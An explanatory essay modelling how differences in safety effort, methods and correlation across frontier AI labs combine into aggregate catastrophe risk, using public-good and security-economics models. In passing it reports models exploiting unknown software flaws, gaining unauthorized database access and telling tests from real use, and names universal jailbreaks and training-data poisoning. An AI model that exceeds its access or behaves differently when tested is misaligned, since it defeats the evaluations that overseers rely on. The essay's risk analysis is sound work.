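# Does variation in safety practice across frontier AI labs raise or lower aggregate risk?

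## What is being asked, and how separate risks combine

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Brookings's *What Is California's AI Safety Law* counts about five to eight companies in that upper tier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.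 Chinese developers include the makers of the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models.

Frontier AI labs differ in how hard they test a model before release, how much they publish about the results, how well they guard the model against theft and how readily they hold it back. Whether those differences raise or lower the combined risk depends heavily on how one lab's failure affects everyone else. This is a separate question from how safe the labs are on average.

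A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. The first ones appeared in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve companies that had done so. The frameworks rely on dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. The results influence which precautions a company takes. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that kind of help.

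A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards, usually on the day of release. SB 53 now requires a similar document. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a "transparency report" that must give the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose any role outside evaluators played in them. Different companies' cards are hard to compare, though. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, point out that labs often test different things, and that even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

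The harms at issue are misuse, loss of control and theft. Misuse means a person using a model to cause harm, such as through a cyberattack. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Theft means someone copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft is not a catastrophe in itself, but whoever has a copy can run the model without its developer's precautions and strip out its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) have since noted in *Trust but Verify* that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

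Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, whichever developer's system causes it. Definitions of catastrophe vary. The statutory text at Counsel Stack sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, while many of the theoretical arguments concern human extinction. The arithmetic for combining risks is the same under either definition.

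### Compared with what?

Suppose three labs have systems with a 1%, a 2% and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. Whether the variation among them raises the risk depends on the alternative it is compared with.

Three labs at 1%, 2% and 12% could be compared with three labs all at the average, 5%. That comparison isolates spread, meaning how far the labs differ in safety with the average held fixed. They could also be compared with a world in which the worst lab matches the middle one, giving 1%, 2% and 2%. That removes most of the spread but also lowers the average from 5% to 1.7%, and most of the benefit comes from extra safety and very little from uniformity. A third possible comparison is with a world in which the most careful lab does not exist and only the 2% and 12% labs remain.

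People making different decisions need different comparisons. A regulator drafting a minimum standard wants to know how much risk would fall if the worst lab improved. An engineer wondering whether a safety-minded company helps by joining the race needs to compare the world with and without that company. These comparisons are easy to confuse. Someone who argues that "careless labs are dangerous, so variation is dangerous" is treating the benefit of improving the worst lab as a benefit of uniformity.

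Developers meet the same ambiguity when they assess their own models. They increasingly measure "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety frameworks and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that already contains the most dangerous models on the market. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a company lower its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Compared with the most dangerous model already available, almost any release appears to add little risk. Bengio and colleagues, writing about models whose weights anyone can download, warn that increments that each seem acceptable can compound into a substantial total. The blog post *Marginal Risk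 Is BS* gives a crude example in which ten companies each add 1% in a month and together add about 10%.

### From three labs to one number

Suppose first that the labs' failures have nothing to do with one another, and that a catastrophe at any of them is a catastrophe for everyone. The chance that all three labs avoid one is the product of their separate chances of avoiding it, so aggregate risk is

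P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

where each p is one lab's chance of causing a catastrophe. Three labs at 5% give 14.3%. Labs at 1%, 2% and 12%, with the same average, give 14.6%.

So spread does raise the risk, by a third of a percentage point. The effect is small because, when the probabilities are small, aggregate risk is close to their sum, which is 15% in both cases. It is slightly below the sum because the sum double-counts cases in which two labs would each have caused a catastrophe. This overlap is slightly larger when labs are equally risky than when their risks differ but have the same average. The effect of spread grows as the risks do. Three labs at 30% each give an aggregate risk of 65.7%, while labs at 5%, 10% and 75% give 78.6%.

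The same multiplication applies within a single lab. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that facing several independent kinds of catastrophic risk raises the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs. A lab with a 2% chance of a misuse catastrophe, a 2% chance of losing control of a system and a 1% chance of a disastrous theft has a 4.9% chance of at least one of them.

Risks are easier to combine when expressed as hazards. A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet, and independent hazards add up over time and across labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing labs, converts a cumulative hazard H into a probability with the formula P = 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11%. Two such labs give H = 0.24 and P of about 21%. Variation in hazard across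 labs doesn't change the aggregate risk if the average stays the same. Hazards of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 carry the same aggregate risk as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12. The earlier example showed a difference of a third of a point only because a 12% probability corresponds to a hazard of nearly 0.128 rather than 0.12.

Other rules for combining labs give quite different results. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone is only as safe as the least careful lab makes them, so aggregate risk is the largest of the three probabilities, 5% for the equal labs and 12% for the unequal ones. The research group FAR.AI takes this view in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, writing that "we're only as safe as the most vulnerable model". The rule suits misuse best, since an attacker who can choose among equally capable models will pick the one with the weakest safeguards. It suits accidents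 less well, because if each lab runs a separate risk, the careful ones still add their 1% and 2%, and the total is more than the worst lab's share.

Under a best-shot rule, everyone is as safe as the most careful or most successful member of the group. For example, one lab might find a way to control advanced systems that protects the whole world, no matter who built the systems. Aggregate risk is then the smallest of the three probabilities, which is 5% if the labs are equal and 1% if they are not, so variation greatly reduces it.

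All these figures assume that each lab's conduct is fixed. A lab may do less if it knows that the others will protect it, or that the least careful lab will undo its efforts anyway, but the combined risk has to be calculated before these reactions can be considered.

### Whoever gets there first

Sometimes neither the best lab nor the worst lab settles the matter. Under a leading-developer rule, the outcome depends on the safety of whichever developer reaches a decisive capability first. If w is each lab's chance of being that developer, and the chances sum to one, aggregate risk is a weighted average:

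R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

If the labs with 1%, 2% and 12% risks have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of leading, respectively, the overall risk is 0.6 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.4%. If the 1% and 12% labs swap chances of leading, the overall risk rises to 0.1 + 0.6 + 7.2 = 7.9%. If all three labs instead had the average risk of 5%, the overall risk would be 5% whichever lab led.

There is a general formula behind this. With N labs,

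R = average p + N × covariance of w and p

To get the covariance, take each lab's chance of leading minus an even share (one third, with three labs), multiply it by the lab's risk minus the average risk, and average the results over the labs. With the careful lab in front, the three products are −1.07, +0.10 and −1.63 percentage points. They sum to −2.6, and 5 − 2.6 = 2.4. With the careless lab in front they sum to +2.9, hence 7.9. Economists use the same identity for industries. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, write an industry's productivity as the plain average across firms plus a covariance between market share and productivity, a decomposition they credit to Olley and Pakes. (They define the covariance as a sum and not an average, which is why no N appears in their version.)

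If a lab's chance of leading is unrelated to how careful it is, the covariance is zero and spread makes no difference. If the two are related, more spread means a bigger effect, which raises or lowers risk depending on the direction of the relationship. Under this rule, measuring how much labs differ is of little use without also knowing which labs are ahead. An obvious worry, explored in models of racing, is that care takes time, so labs with a higher p would also tend to have a higher w, which would raise the overall risk.

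The rule also rests on the strong assumption that an aligned superintelligence, once built, prevents any later misaligned one. A reader's comment under *Marginal Risk Is BS* gives an example that uses this assumption. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of aligning it well enough that it would not, and all are equally likely to get there first. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. If the first system could not stop the others, each later developer would bring a further chance of disaster.

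The commenter's example assumes that all the developers are equally careless, and the result changes a good deal if they are not. If the third developer has a 50% chance of getting alignment right and nothing else changes, the risk with all three is about 76%, ten points lower than with only the two careless ones. Adding the third developer leaves the risk unchanged if its chance of success is roughly 19%, compared with 10% for each of the others. It has to be clearly better than they are to lower the risk, because adding it also makes it more likely that somebody builds the AI at all.

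The results below come from applying each comparison and each rule to the three labs, whose risks are 1%, 2% and 12%. Under the leading-developer rule, when the best lab is absent, its chance of leading is divided between the other two in proportion to their own chances.

| How the labs combine | 1%, 2%, 12% | All at 5% | Worst raised to 2% | Best lab absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 14.6% | 14.3% | 4.9% | 13.8% |
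| Only the worst lab counts | 12% | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| Best lab protects everyone | 1% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Leader decides, careful lab likeliest | 2.4% | 5% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Leader decides, careless lab likeliest | 7.9% | 5% | 1.9% | 8.7% |

Improving safety at the worst lab lowers aggregate risk or leaves it unchanged under every rule for combining risks. Bringing all labs to their average level of safety lowers risk a great deal if the worst lab determines the outcome, but raises it if the best lab does. The effect of having a careful lab at all also depends on the rule. If labs fail independently, the careful lab slightly raises the total risk because it is one more possible source of failure. If the leading lab determines the outcome, having the careful lab lowers the risk, most of all when that lab has a good chance of leading.

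### Spread in effort

Labs choose how many people, how much computing power and how many months to put into safety, and their probability of failure follows from those choices. Accounting for this changes the answer for independent failures, where variation across labs had looked almost harmless.

Gan's model multiplies hazard by e^(−S), where S is a stock of safety knowledge. In its illustrative calibration, a year of safety research at the standard rate adds about 1.03 units to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A second year cuts the remaining hazard by the same proportion. Because each unit of S removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard, the first unit reduces it the most.

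Suppose each of three labs has a hazard of 0.2 × e^(−s), where s is its own effort. If all three make an effort of 1, each has a hazard of 0.074, the total is 0.221 and aggregate risk is 19.8%. If the same total effort is split 0, 1 and 2, the hazards are 0.200, 0.074 and 0.027. They total 0.301, and aggregate risk is 26.0%, about six percentage points higher.

Moving one unit of effort from one lab to another raises the first lab's hazard by 0.126 and lowers the second's by only 0.047. If safety-minded researchers all gather at one company, they make it safer, but the risk at the places they left rises by more, at least in this simple set-up.

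Variation can also raise aggregate risk when the risk curve is not exponential. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance, gives each developer an independent chance of 1/(1 + s) of causing a disaster that hits everyone, where s is its safety effort. If three labs each have an effort of 19, each lab's risk is 5% and aggregate risk is 14.3%, as before. If their efforts are 9, 19 and 29, their risks are 10%, 5% and 3.3%, and aggregate risk is about 17%. Aggregate risk rises because the curve falls steeply at first and flattens later, so dropping below the average effort adds more risk than rising above it by the same amount removes.

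A curve of another shape would reverse the result. Some precautions do nothing until they are complete, just as locking a door doesn't secure a building with an open window. Suppose a lab's hazard is 0.2 at any effort below 2 and 0.02 at 2 or above. If three labs each make an effort of 1, none of them lowers its hazard, and aggregate risk is 45%. If their efforts are 0, 1 and 2, one lab reaches the threshold, and aggregate risk is 34%. Safety research probably looks more like the smooth curve, where the easy problems are solved first, but security against a determined thief could well have a threshold.

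Variation in effort also stops mattering if labs share the results. Under a total-effort rule, each lab's safety depends on the sum of all labs' efforts. If the labs in the smooth example published all their safety findings and could all use them, each would benefit from 3 units of effort, and aggregate risk would be 2.9% whether the contributions were 1, 1 and 1 or 0, 1 and 2. In this example, sharing findings lowers risk far more than evening out effort does, though a lab that can use the others' findings without contributing has less reason to produce its own.

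"The same average" is therefore ambiguous. Groups of labs with the same average probability of catastrophe differ in aggregate risk by a fraction of a point, while groups with the same average effort can differ by several points. Someone comparing incident rates would be using the first kind of average, and someone comparing budgets or staff would be using the second, so they could disagree about whether the differences among the same three companies matter without either making a mistake.

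### Different care and different methods

Two labs can be equally careful in different ways. They may train their models with different techniques, monitor them with different tools and hire different outsiders to attack them. This kind of variation affects how likely the labs are to fail together, without changing each lab's own risk.

The assumption of independence is doubtful in any case. *Marginal Risk Is BS* concedes that the developers all build on similar technology, so if the danger comes from that technology being fundamentally unsafe, one lab's failure makes failures at the others more likely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, lists causes that could strike many companies at once: poisoned data that compromises every developer's training, "universal jailbreaks" that defeat many models' safeguards, and flaws in a protocol that nearly everyone has adopted.

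If three labs share one method with a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, there is a 5% chance that all of them fail and a 95% chance that none do. If they use separate methods, each with an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one lab fails is 14.3%, and the chance that all fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. In the mixed case below, half of each lab's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from a flaw of its own.

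| Three labs, each at 5% | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| One shared flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Half shared, half separate | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| Separate flaws | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

Uniform methods therefore help when a single failure is fatal, but they do harm when one success is enough. As an example of the second case, the insurance paper notes that most companies that build applications on AI models keep a backup with another provider, and that providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, so a fault in one need not disable them all. If every provider used the same model, the backup would not protect against a fault in that model.

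Shared failures also change the weakest-link and best-shot figures. Suppose the three unequal labs face the same trials, and any trial that defeats one lab also defeats every less careful lab. Then the chance that at least one lab fails is the worst lab's 12%, and the chance that all of them fail is the best lab's 1%. If their failures were fully independent, these chances would be 14.6% and 0.0024%. So the dispute about whether the worst lab or the sum of the labs determines the risk is partly a dispute about how correlated their failures are.

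Copying the safest lab can therefore lower or raise aggregate risk. Suppose the 2% and 12% labs adopt the 1% lab's method, along with its one possible flaw. If any single failure is a catastrophe, aggregate risk drops from 14.6% to 1%. But if one working system is enough to prevent catastrophe, the chance that none works rises from 0.0024% to 1%, about 400 times higher, even though no individual lab has become less safe.

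Most arguments about catastrophic AI, including Gan's model, take the first view, in which a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. The second view is more plausible for testing. Suppose three labs test similar models for the same dangerous capability, and each test has a 30% chance of missing it. One detection is enough to warn everybody, provided the lab that makes it reports it. If the tests are independent, all three miss the capability 2.7% of the time, but if they are the same test with the same blind spot, they all miss it 30% of the time. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and the whole industry could share this weakness in testing if every lab's tests looked alike.

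## Public-good models: weakest link, total effort and best shot

The calculations so far took each lab's safety effort as given. In practice, a lab chooses how much to spend on safety based partly on what it expects other labs to do. Economists study such choices as contributions to public goods, which benefit everyone once they exist, including those who didn't help pay for them. A low chance of an AI catastrophe is a public good in this sense. The usual problem with public goods is free riding, which means contributing little because you benefit from others' contributions anyway.

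In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the severity of this problem depends on how contributions combine. Economists had mostly assumed that they add up. His main counterexample, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to compare three rules for combining contributions. Under total effort, the strength of a single wall depends on all the builders' combined work. Under weakest link, the wall's height varies and its lowest stretch determines how well it protects the city. Under best shot, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

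Free riding doesn't work on Anarchia. In a two-person version that Brooks takes from a textbook, contributing costs 1, and each person receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. Each person therefore ends up with 1 if both contribute, while a free rider gets nothing. So people tend to underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. Hirshleifer thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing his part. Best-shot goods fare worse, because only the highest wall counts and everyone would rather somebody else built it.

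The weakest-link rule can also keep protection low. Nobody gains by building a dyke higher than the lowest neighbour's, so people who expect one-foot dykes will build to that height.

### Varian's model

Varian turned these ideas into a model of computer security, and it carries over easily to labs. Two labs choose efforts x₁ and x₂. The chance that nothing goes wrong is P(F), where F is the sum of the efforts, the smaller of them or the larger, depending on the rule. Lab i values success at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its payoff is

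P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Each extra unit of F raises P by less than the one before. A lab that can raise F by itself keeps adding effort until vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ, where P′ is the increase in the chance of success per unit of extra effort. This condition sets each lab's target, the level of F at which it would stop. Labs with a higher ratio of benefit to cost have higher targets.

A lab's target level of effort is higher when its ratio of benefit to cost is higher. Under total effort, a lab supplies only the difference between its target and the other lab's effort. The lab with the higher target still wants more after the other is satisfied, so in equilibrium (when neither lab gains by changing its effort alone) it does all the work and determines everyone's safety. Under the weakest-link rule, a lab matches the other's effort up to its own target. Any common level between zero and the lower target is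 then an equilibrium. The highest of these is best for both labs, and there the lab with the lower ratio determines everyone's safety.

Suppose P = 1 − e^(−F) and each lab values success at 1. Then P′ = e^(−F), so the chance of failure at a lab's target equals its unit cost. If both labs have a unit cost of 0.25, reliability is 75% under either rule. If one has a unit cost of 0.1 and the other 0.4, the average is still 0.25, but reliability now depends on the rule. The table also gives the level that would be best for the two labs jointly.

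| | Costs 0.25 and 0.25 | Costs 0.1 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort, labs choose separately | 75% | 90% |
| Total effort, joint optimum | 87.5% | 95% |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 75% | 60% |
| Weakest link, joint optimum | 75% | 75% |

The same difference between labs cuts the chance of failure from 25% to 10% under total effort and raises it to 40% under weakest link. Under weakest link, equal labs reach the joint optimum without coordination if they settle on the best equilibrium, so the whole shortfall in the unequal case comes from the difference between them. Under total effort, labs fall short of the joint optimum whether or not they are equal, and the lab that does the work gets a payoff of 0.67, against 0.90 for the lab that does nothing.

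A high unit cost can represent a shortage of safety engineers, or pressure to meet a release date because rivals are close behind. A low value of success also lowers a lab's target, so two labs with identical budgets and skills will have different targets if one of them thinks the danger is exaggerated.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with only the lab that has the best ratio contributing. That is right for costs of 0.1 and 0.4, but not for every pair. Suppose the costs are 0.2 and 0.3, and the 0.3 lab already provides 70% reliability. The cheaper lab can't add to that protection, because only the larger effort counts. To raise reliability to 80%, it would have to spend 0.32 on building its own protection from scratch, and it won't. So either lab may end up as the sole provider, with 70% or 80% reliability, compared with 75% when both costs are 0.25. Cornes and Hartley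 (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove the general version, in which there is one equilibrium for each member with enough at stake to act alone. Under best shot, a large difference in cost helps, but a moderate one may do harm if the higher-cost lab becomes the sole provider.

The order in which labs move also matters. Under total effort, the lab with a cost of 0.2 can publicly commit to doing nothing and leave the other to supply 70%, which raises its own payoff from 0.48 to 0.70. Varian shows that moving in sequence never improves reliability under this rule and sometimes lowers it. Under weakest link, moving in sequence removes the bad equilibria, because the first lab knows that the second will match its level of safety up to the second's own target. A public commitment to a level of safety is therefore more useful under weakest link than under total effort.

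In Varian's model, adding labs changes reliability under total effort or weakest link only if the labs differ. Suppose each lab's unit cost is drawn uniformly at random between 0.1 and 0.4. With one lab, expected reliability is 75%. With two labs it is 80% under total effort and 70% under weakest link, and with nine it is 87% and 63%. A new lab matters only if it is more willing to put effort into safety than every existing lab, or less willing than every existing lab.

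### Who should pay

The right liability rule also differs. Varian finds that under total effort, a court should hold the lab that can reduce risk at the lowest cost liable for the other's losses. With a unit cost of 0.1, that lab then acts as if success were worth 2, and reliability rises from 90% to 95%. If the damages go to the other lab, that lab is fully insured and makes no effort, which does no harm because its effort wasn't needed.

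Under weakest link, the same arrangement would reduce effective safety effort to zero, because a fully insured lab would make no effort and the lowest effort determines everyone's safety. Varian's solution is a standard of due care, under which a lab pays for a failure only if its own effort fell short of the standard. In the example with costs of 0.1 and 0.4, the right standard is an effort of 1.39. The high-cost lab would stop at 0.92 if left alone, but the extra effort becomes worth making when falling below the standard means bearing the other lab's loss as well as its own. With a standard, the labs also know which of the many possible equilibria to expect.

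Both remedies assume that the company can pay, but no company can compensate people for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. A standard that a regulator enforces in advance is therefore probably more realistic.

When safety depends on the sum of contributors' efforts, a minimum standard that binds only some of them can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it. When the regulator imposes a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone, the developer free rides, investing less in safety because the specialist must reach the minimum regardless. The final product can then be less safe than with no rule. A requirement that also covered the developer would leave less room for free riding.

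### Between the pure rules

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, gives a formula for intermediate cases. It is a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. For three contributors, weights of 1, 1 and 1 give total effort, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 give weakest link. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. Goods of this kind, which Richard Cornes analysed in 1993, are called weaker-link goods. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, define them as goods for which a given increase brings the most benefit when the smallest contributor makes it. The reverse case is a better-shot good, and their example is the polio vaccine, where the second-best effort also brought benefits.

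Independent hazards belong among the weaker-link cases. In the earlier example, where a lab's hazard was 0.2 × e^(−s), one more unit of effort lowers the hazard by 0.126 for a lab with an effort of 0, by 0.047 for a lab at 1 and by 0.017 for a lab at 2. Under pure total effort the three numbers would be equal, and under pure weakest link the last two would be zero. An earlier version of Cornes and Hartley's paper, *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (2006), covers sums in which each member's contribution has its own diminishing returns, and proves that such games have a single equilibrium.

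It is worth putting these hazards into Varian's payoff to see what the labs would choose. If H is the sum of the labs' hazards, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H). With success again worth 1 to each lab, a lab with hazard hᵢ stops adding effort when hᵢ × e^(−H) = cᵢ. Adding up this condition over all the labs gives

H × e^(−H) = sum of the labs' unit costs

In this model, aggregate risk does not depend on how the costs are divided among the labs. Two labs with unit costs of 0.05 each have hazards of about 0.056, and aggregate risk is 10.6%. If the costs are 0.02 and 0.08, the hazards are about 0.022 and 0.089, and aggregate risk is still 10.6%. By contrast, a spread in costs lowers risk in the total-effort model and raises it in the weakest-link model.

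This is consistent with the earlier finding that unequal effort raises the sum of independent hazards, because that comparison held total effort fixed. Here total effort rises from about 2.5 to 3.0, because the lab with lower safety costs makes more effort. The increase in total effort exactly offsets the effect of unequal effort because the hazard curve is exponential. If hazard falls as 1/(1 + s) instead, unequal costs lower the risk slightly.

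Diminishing returns can also bring back free riding. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. When returns diminish slowly, it is an equilibrium for both to contribute two units, and each has a net gain of 4. When returns diminish faster, contributing two units each would still give both a net gain of 4, but either could gain more by contributing less. In the only stable outcomes, one country contributes a single unit for a net gain of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gains 3.

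Cornes and Hartley raise a more serious doubt about the common assumption that a weakest-link group will find its best equilibrium. They combine contributions g with the formula G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ). Setting ρ to 1 gives the plain sum, and as ρ becomes very negative, G approaches the smallest contribution. For each value of ρ between these extremes, the weaker-link game has one equilibrium, but as ρ falls, those equilibria don't approach the best weakest-link outcome. In one version of their example, each member of a perfectly coordinated group contributes half of its resources. In the limit of the weaker-link games, each contributes a third in a group of two and one eleventh in a group of ten.

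This is because when everyone is nearly level, one member's extra unit achieves little until the others catch up, and even less in a larger group. So the 60% in Varian's example is best read as an upper bound. Experiments with people also give little support to the optimistic assumption. If Cornes and Hartley's limit is the better guide, adding labs lowers safety even when all of them are equally careful.

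### Helping the weakest member

If the least careful lab sets the limit for everyone, the others have a selfish reason to help it. Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler worked out when such help benefits the helper. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) sets out a version in which two countries divide their wealth between private consumption and a weakest-link good. If both countries care equally about consumption and the good, a gift of money benefits the giver when the poorer country has less than a third of the total wealth.

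Suppose two countries have a total wealth of 10, of which the poorer has 1. The richer country can do nothing, give the poorer one money, or pay directly for its share of the public good, as when one country sends medical teams to another during an epidemic. These are the results when the richer country makes its best choice under each arrangement, with payoffs in the model's own units.

| | Level of the public good | Richer country's payoff | Poorer country's payoff |
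|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.50 |
| Money | 1.67 | 2.89 | 1.67 |
| Direct provision | 2.25 | 3.18 | 1.50 |

Money and direct provision both make both countries better off. Direct provision achieves the most protection because the recipient can't spend it on anything else. When the two countries are closer in wealth, the two kinds of help can have the same effect, and above the one-third threshold the richer country gives nothing. Caparrós and Finus observe in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology* that direct provision basically turns a weakest-link problem into a total-effort one. They also find that, among countries with different interests, no stable agreement raises protection above what the countries would provide separately unless members can pay each other. Suitable payments make an effective agreement possible, but the kinds of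 difference that make agreements stable are also the kinds for which cooperation gains little.

For AI labs, direct provision would mean giving away safeguards, test suites or monitoring software. Software costs almost nothing to copy, whereas the richer country in the table has to pay for each unit twice, so this should be an even better bargain. In Varian's terms, a tool that cut the careless lab's unit cost from 0.4 to 0.1 would allow reliability to rise from 60% to 90%. Giving a lab money is less attractive, because the lab could spend it on building a more capable model.

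The analogy is weakest on motive. In Vicary and Sandler's model, the poorer country wants protection as much as the richer one but can't afford it. Some labs may be in that position. But if a lab neglects safety because its managers doubt the danger or want to release sooner, free software solves only part of the problem. The lab still has to install it, accept the delays it causes and act on what it finds.

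Some safety tools also make models more useful. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They consider monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and access controls fairly safe to share. Research on aligning models or overseeing very capable ones is harder to separate from research on improving them. Sharing it may make the weakest lab both safer and more capable, and which effect is larger has to be judged tool by tool.

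### When one lab can act for everyone

An airline that screens its own baggage can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal called this problem interdependent security. Suppose a disaster would cost either of two firms 100, and a firm that takes no precautions has a 10% chance of causing itself a disaster and a 20% chance of causing the other firm one. Precautions then save a firm 10 on average if the other firm takes them too, but only 8 if it doesn't, because a fifth of the time the other firm would have caused the disaster anyway. If precautions cost 8.5, each firm will take them only if it expects the other to.

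Here a small difference in costs can help, but a large one can hurt. If precautions cost each firm 8.5, both may get stuck taking none. If they cost 7.5 and 9.5, the first firm takes them whatever the second does, which makes them worthwhile for the second too. If they cost 6.5 and 10.5, the second firm never takes them. Among labs, the size of the effect depends on how dangerous they think their rivals are. If a lab thinks there is a 12% chance that its rivals will destroy everything, its own precautions are worth 88% of what they would be worth if its rivals were perfectly safe. If it thinks the chance is 75%, they are worth only 25% of that amount, so deep pessimism about rivals can lead a lab to take fewer precautions.

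Labs that want the same thing can still take a harmful step if they disagree about the facts, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. Each of several well-meaning actors estimates whether a step would do more good than harm, and any one of them can take it for everybody. The step happens if the most optimistic actor favours it, even if the rest are opposed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to frontier AI firms and concludes that even purely altruistic companies would need some way to coordinate.

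Suppose releasing a model would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each lab's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each lab then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. If five labs make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them does so is 58%. Halving the standard deviation reduces that chance to 11%. Less variation in judgement clearly lowers the risk here, and labs could achieve this by pooling their evidence or by agreeing to act only when most of them favour a step, although pooling doesn't correct an error they all share.

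A related argument for keeping labs alike is that a single lab can advance the frontier of capability, but holding it back takes all of them. Suppose five labs would each test a dangerous new capability for 12 months before releasing it. The world would get it in month 12. If they would instead test for 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months, the average would be the same, but the world would get it in month 8, and the extra testing by the last two labs wouldn't delay that.

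The asymmetry is partial. If the 8-month lab waits, the date moves to month 10, so a leader acting alone can delay it by as much as its lead over the next lab. A careless lab can push the frontier only if it is already close to it.

The argument also assumes that an unusually careful lab can contribute only delay. Such a lab could be valuable if it found a safety method that the others then adopted. Suppose finding a usable method requires research one standard deviation better than the average lab's. Any one lab has a 16% chance of doing research that good, and the chance that at least one of five does is 58%. The same arithmetic made the unilateralist's curse look so bad. Whether the careless or the careful outlier matters more depends partly on what would happen if every lab took average care. Variation mostly adds ways to fail if average care is enough, but it offers some chance of escape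 if average care would probably end in disaster. The case for uniformity is strongest for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, because no later discovery by a careful lab will undo them.

### Which rule fits which risk

Blomquist and colleagues treat common standards for safety assessment as a total-effort problem, basic safeguards and monitoring wherever anyone develops or uses AI as a weakest-link problem, and breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended) as best-shot problems. This classification seems broadly right, although a breakthrough protects only one lab until the others learn of it and use it.

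Labs differ in capability as well as care, so misuse risk depends on the weakest safeguard among the models capable of the task. An unguarded model is no use to someone planning a biological attack if it isn't capable enough to help. The weakest safeguard that matters can change over time as more models become capable. A careless lab whose models are a year away from that level doesn't add to the risk yet, but it will when they reach it, unless defences outside the labs have improved by then.

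Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) add a "weakest-target" game to the older models of computer security. In this game, the attacker goes after whoever has the poorest protection and leaves the others unharmed. A thief who would accept any advanced model will choose a lab in this way, but a stolen model is dangerous to everybody, so the consequences follow the weakest-link rule. Improving security at the second-worst lab does little against such a thief. If the thief wants one particular lab's model, the risk of theft depends on that lab's own security.

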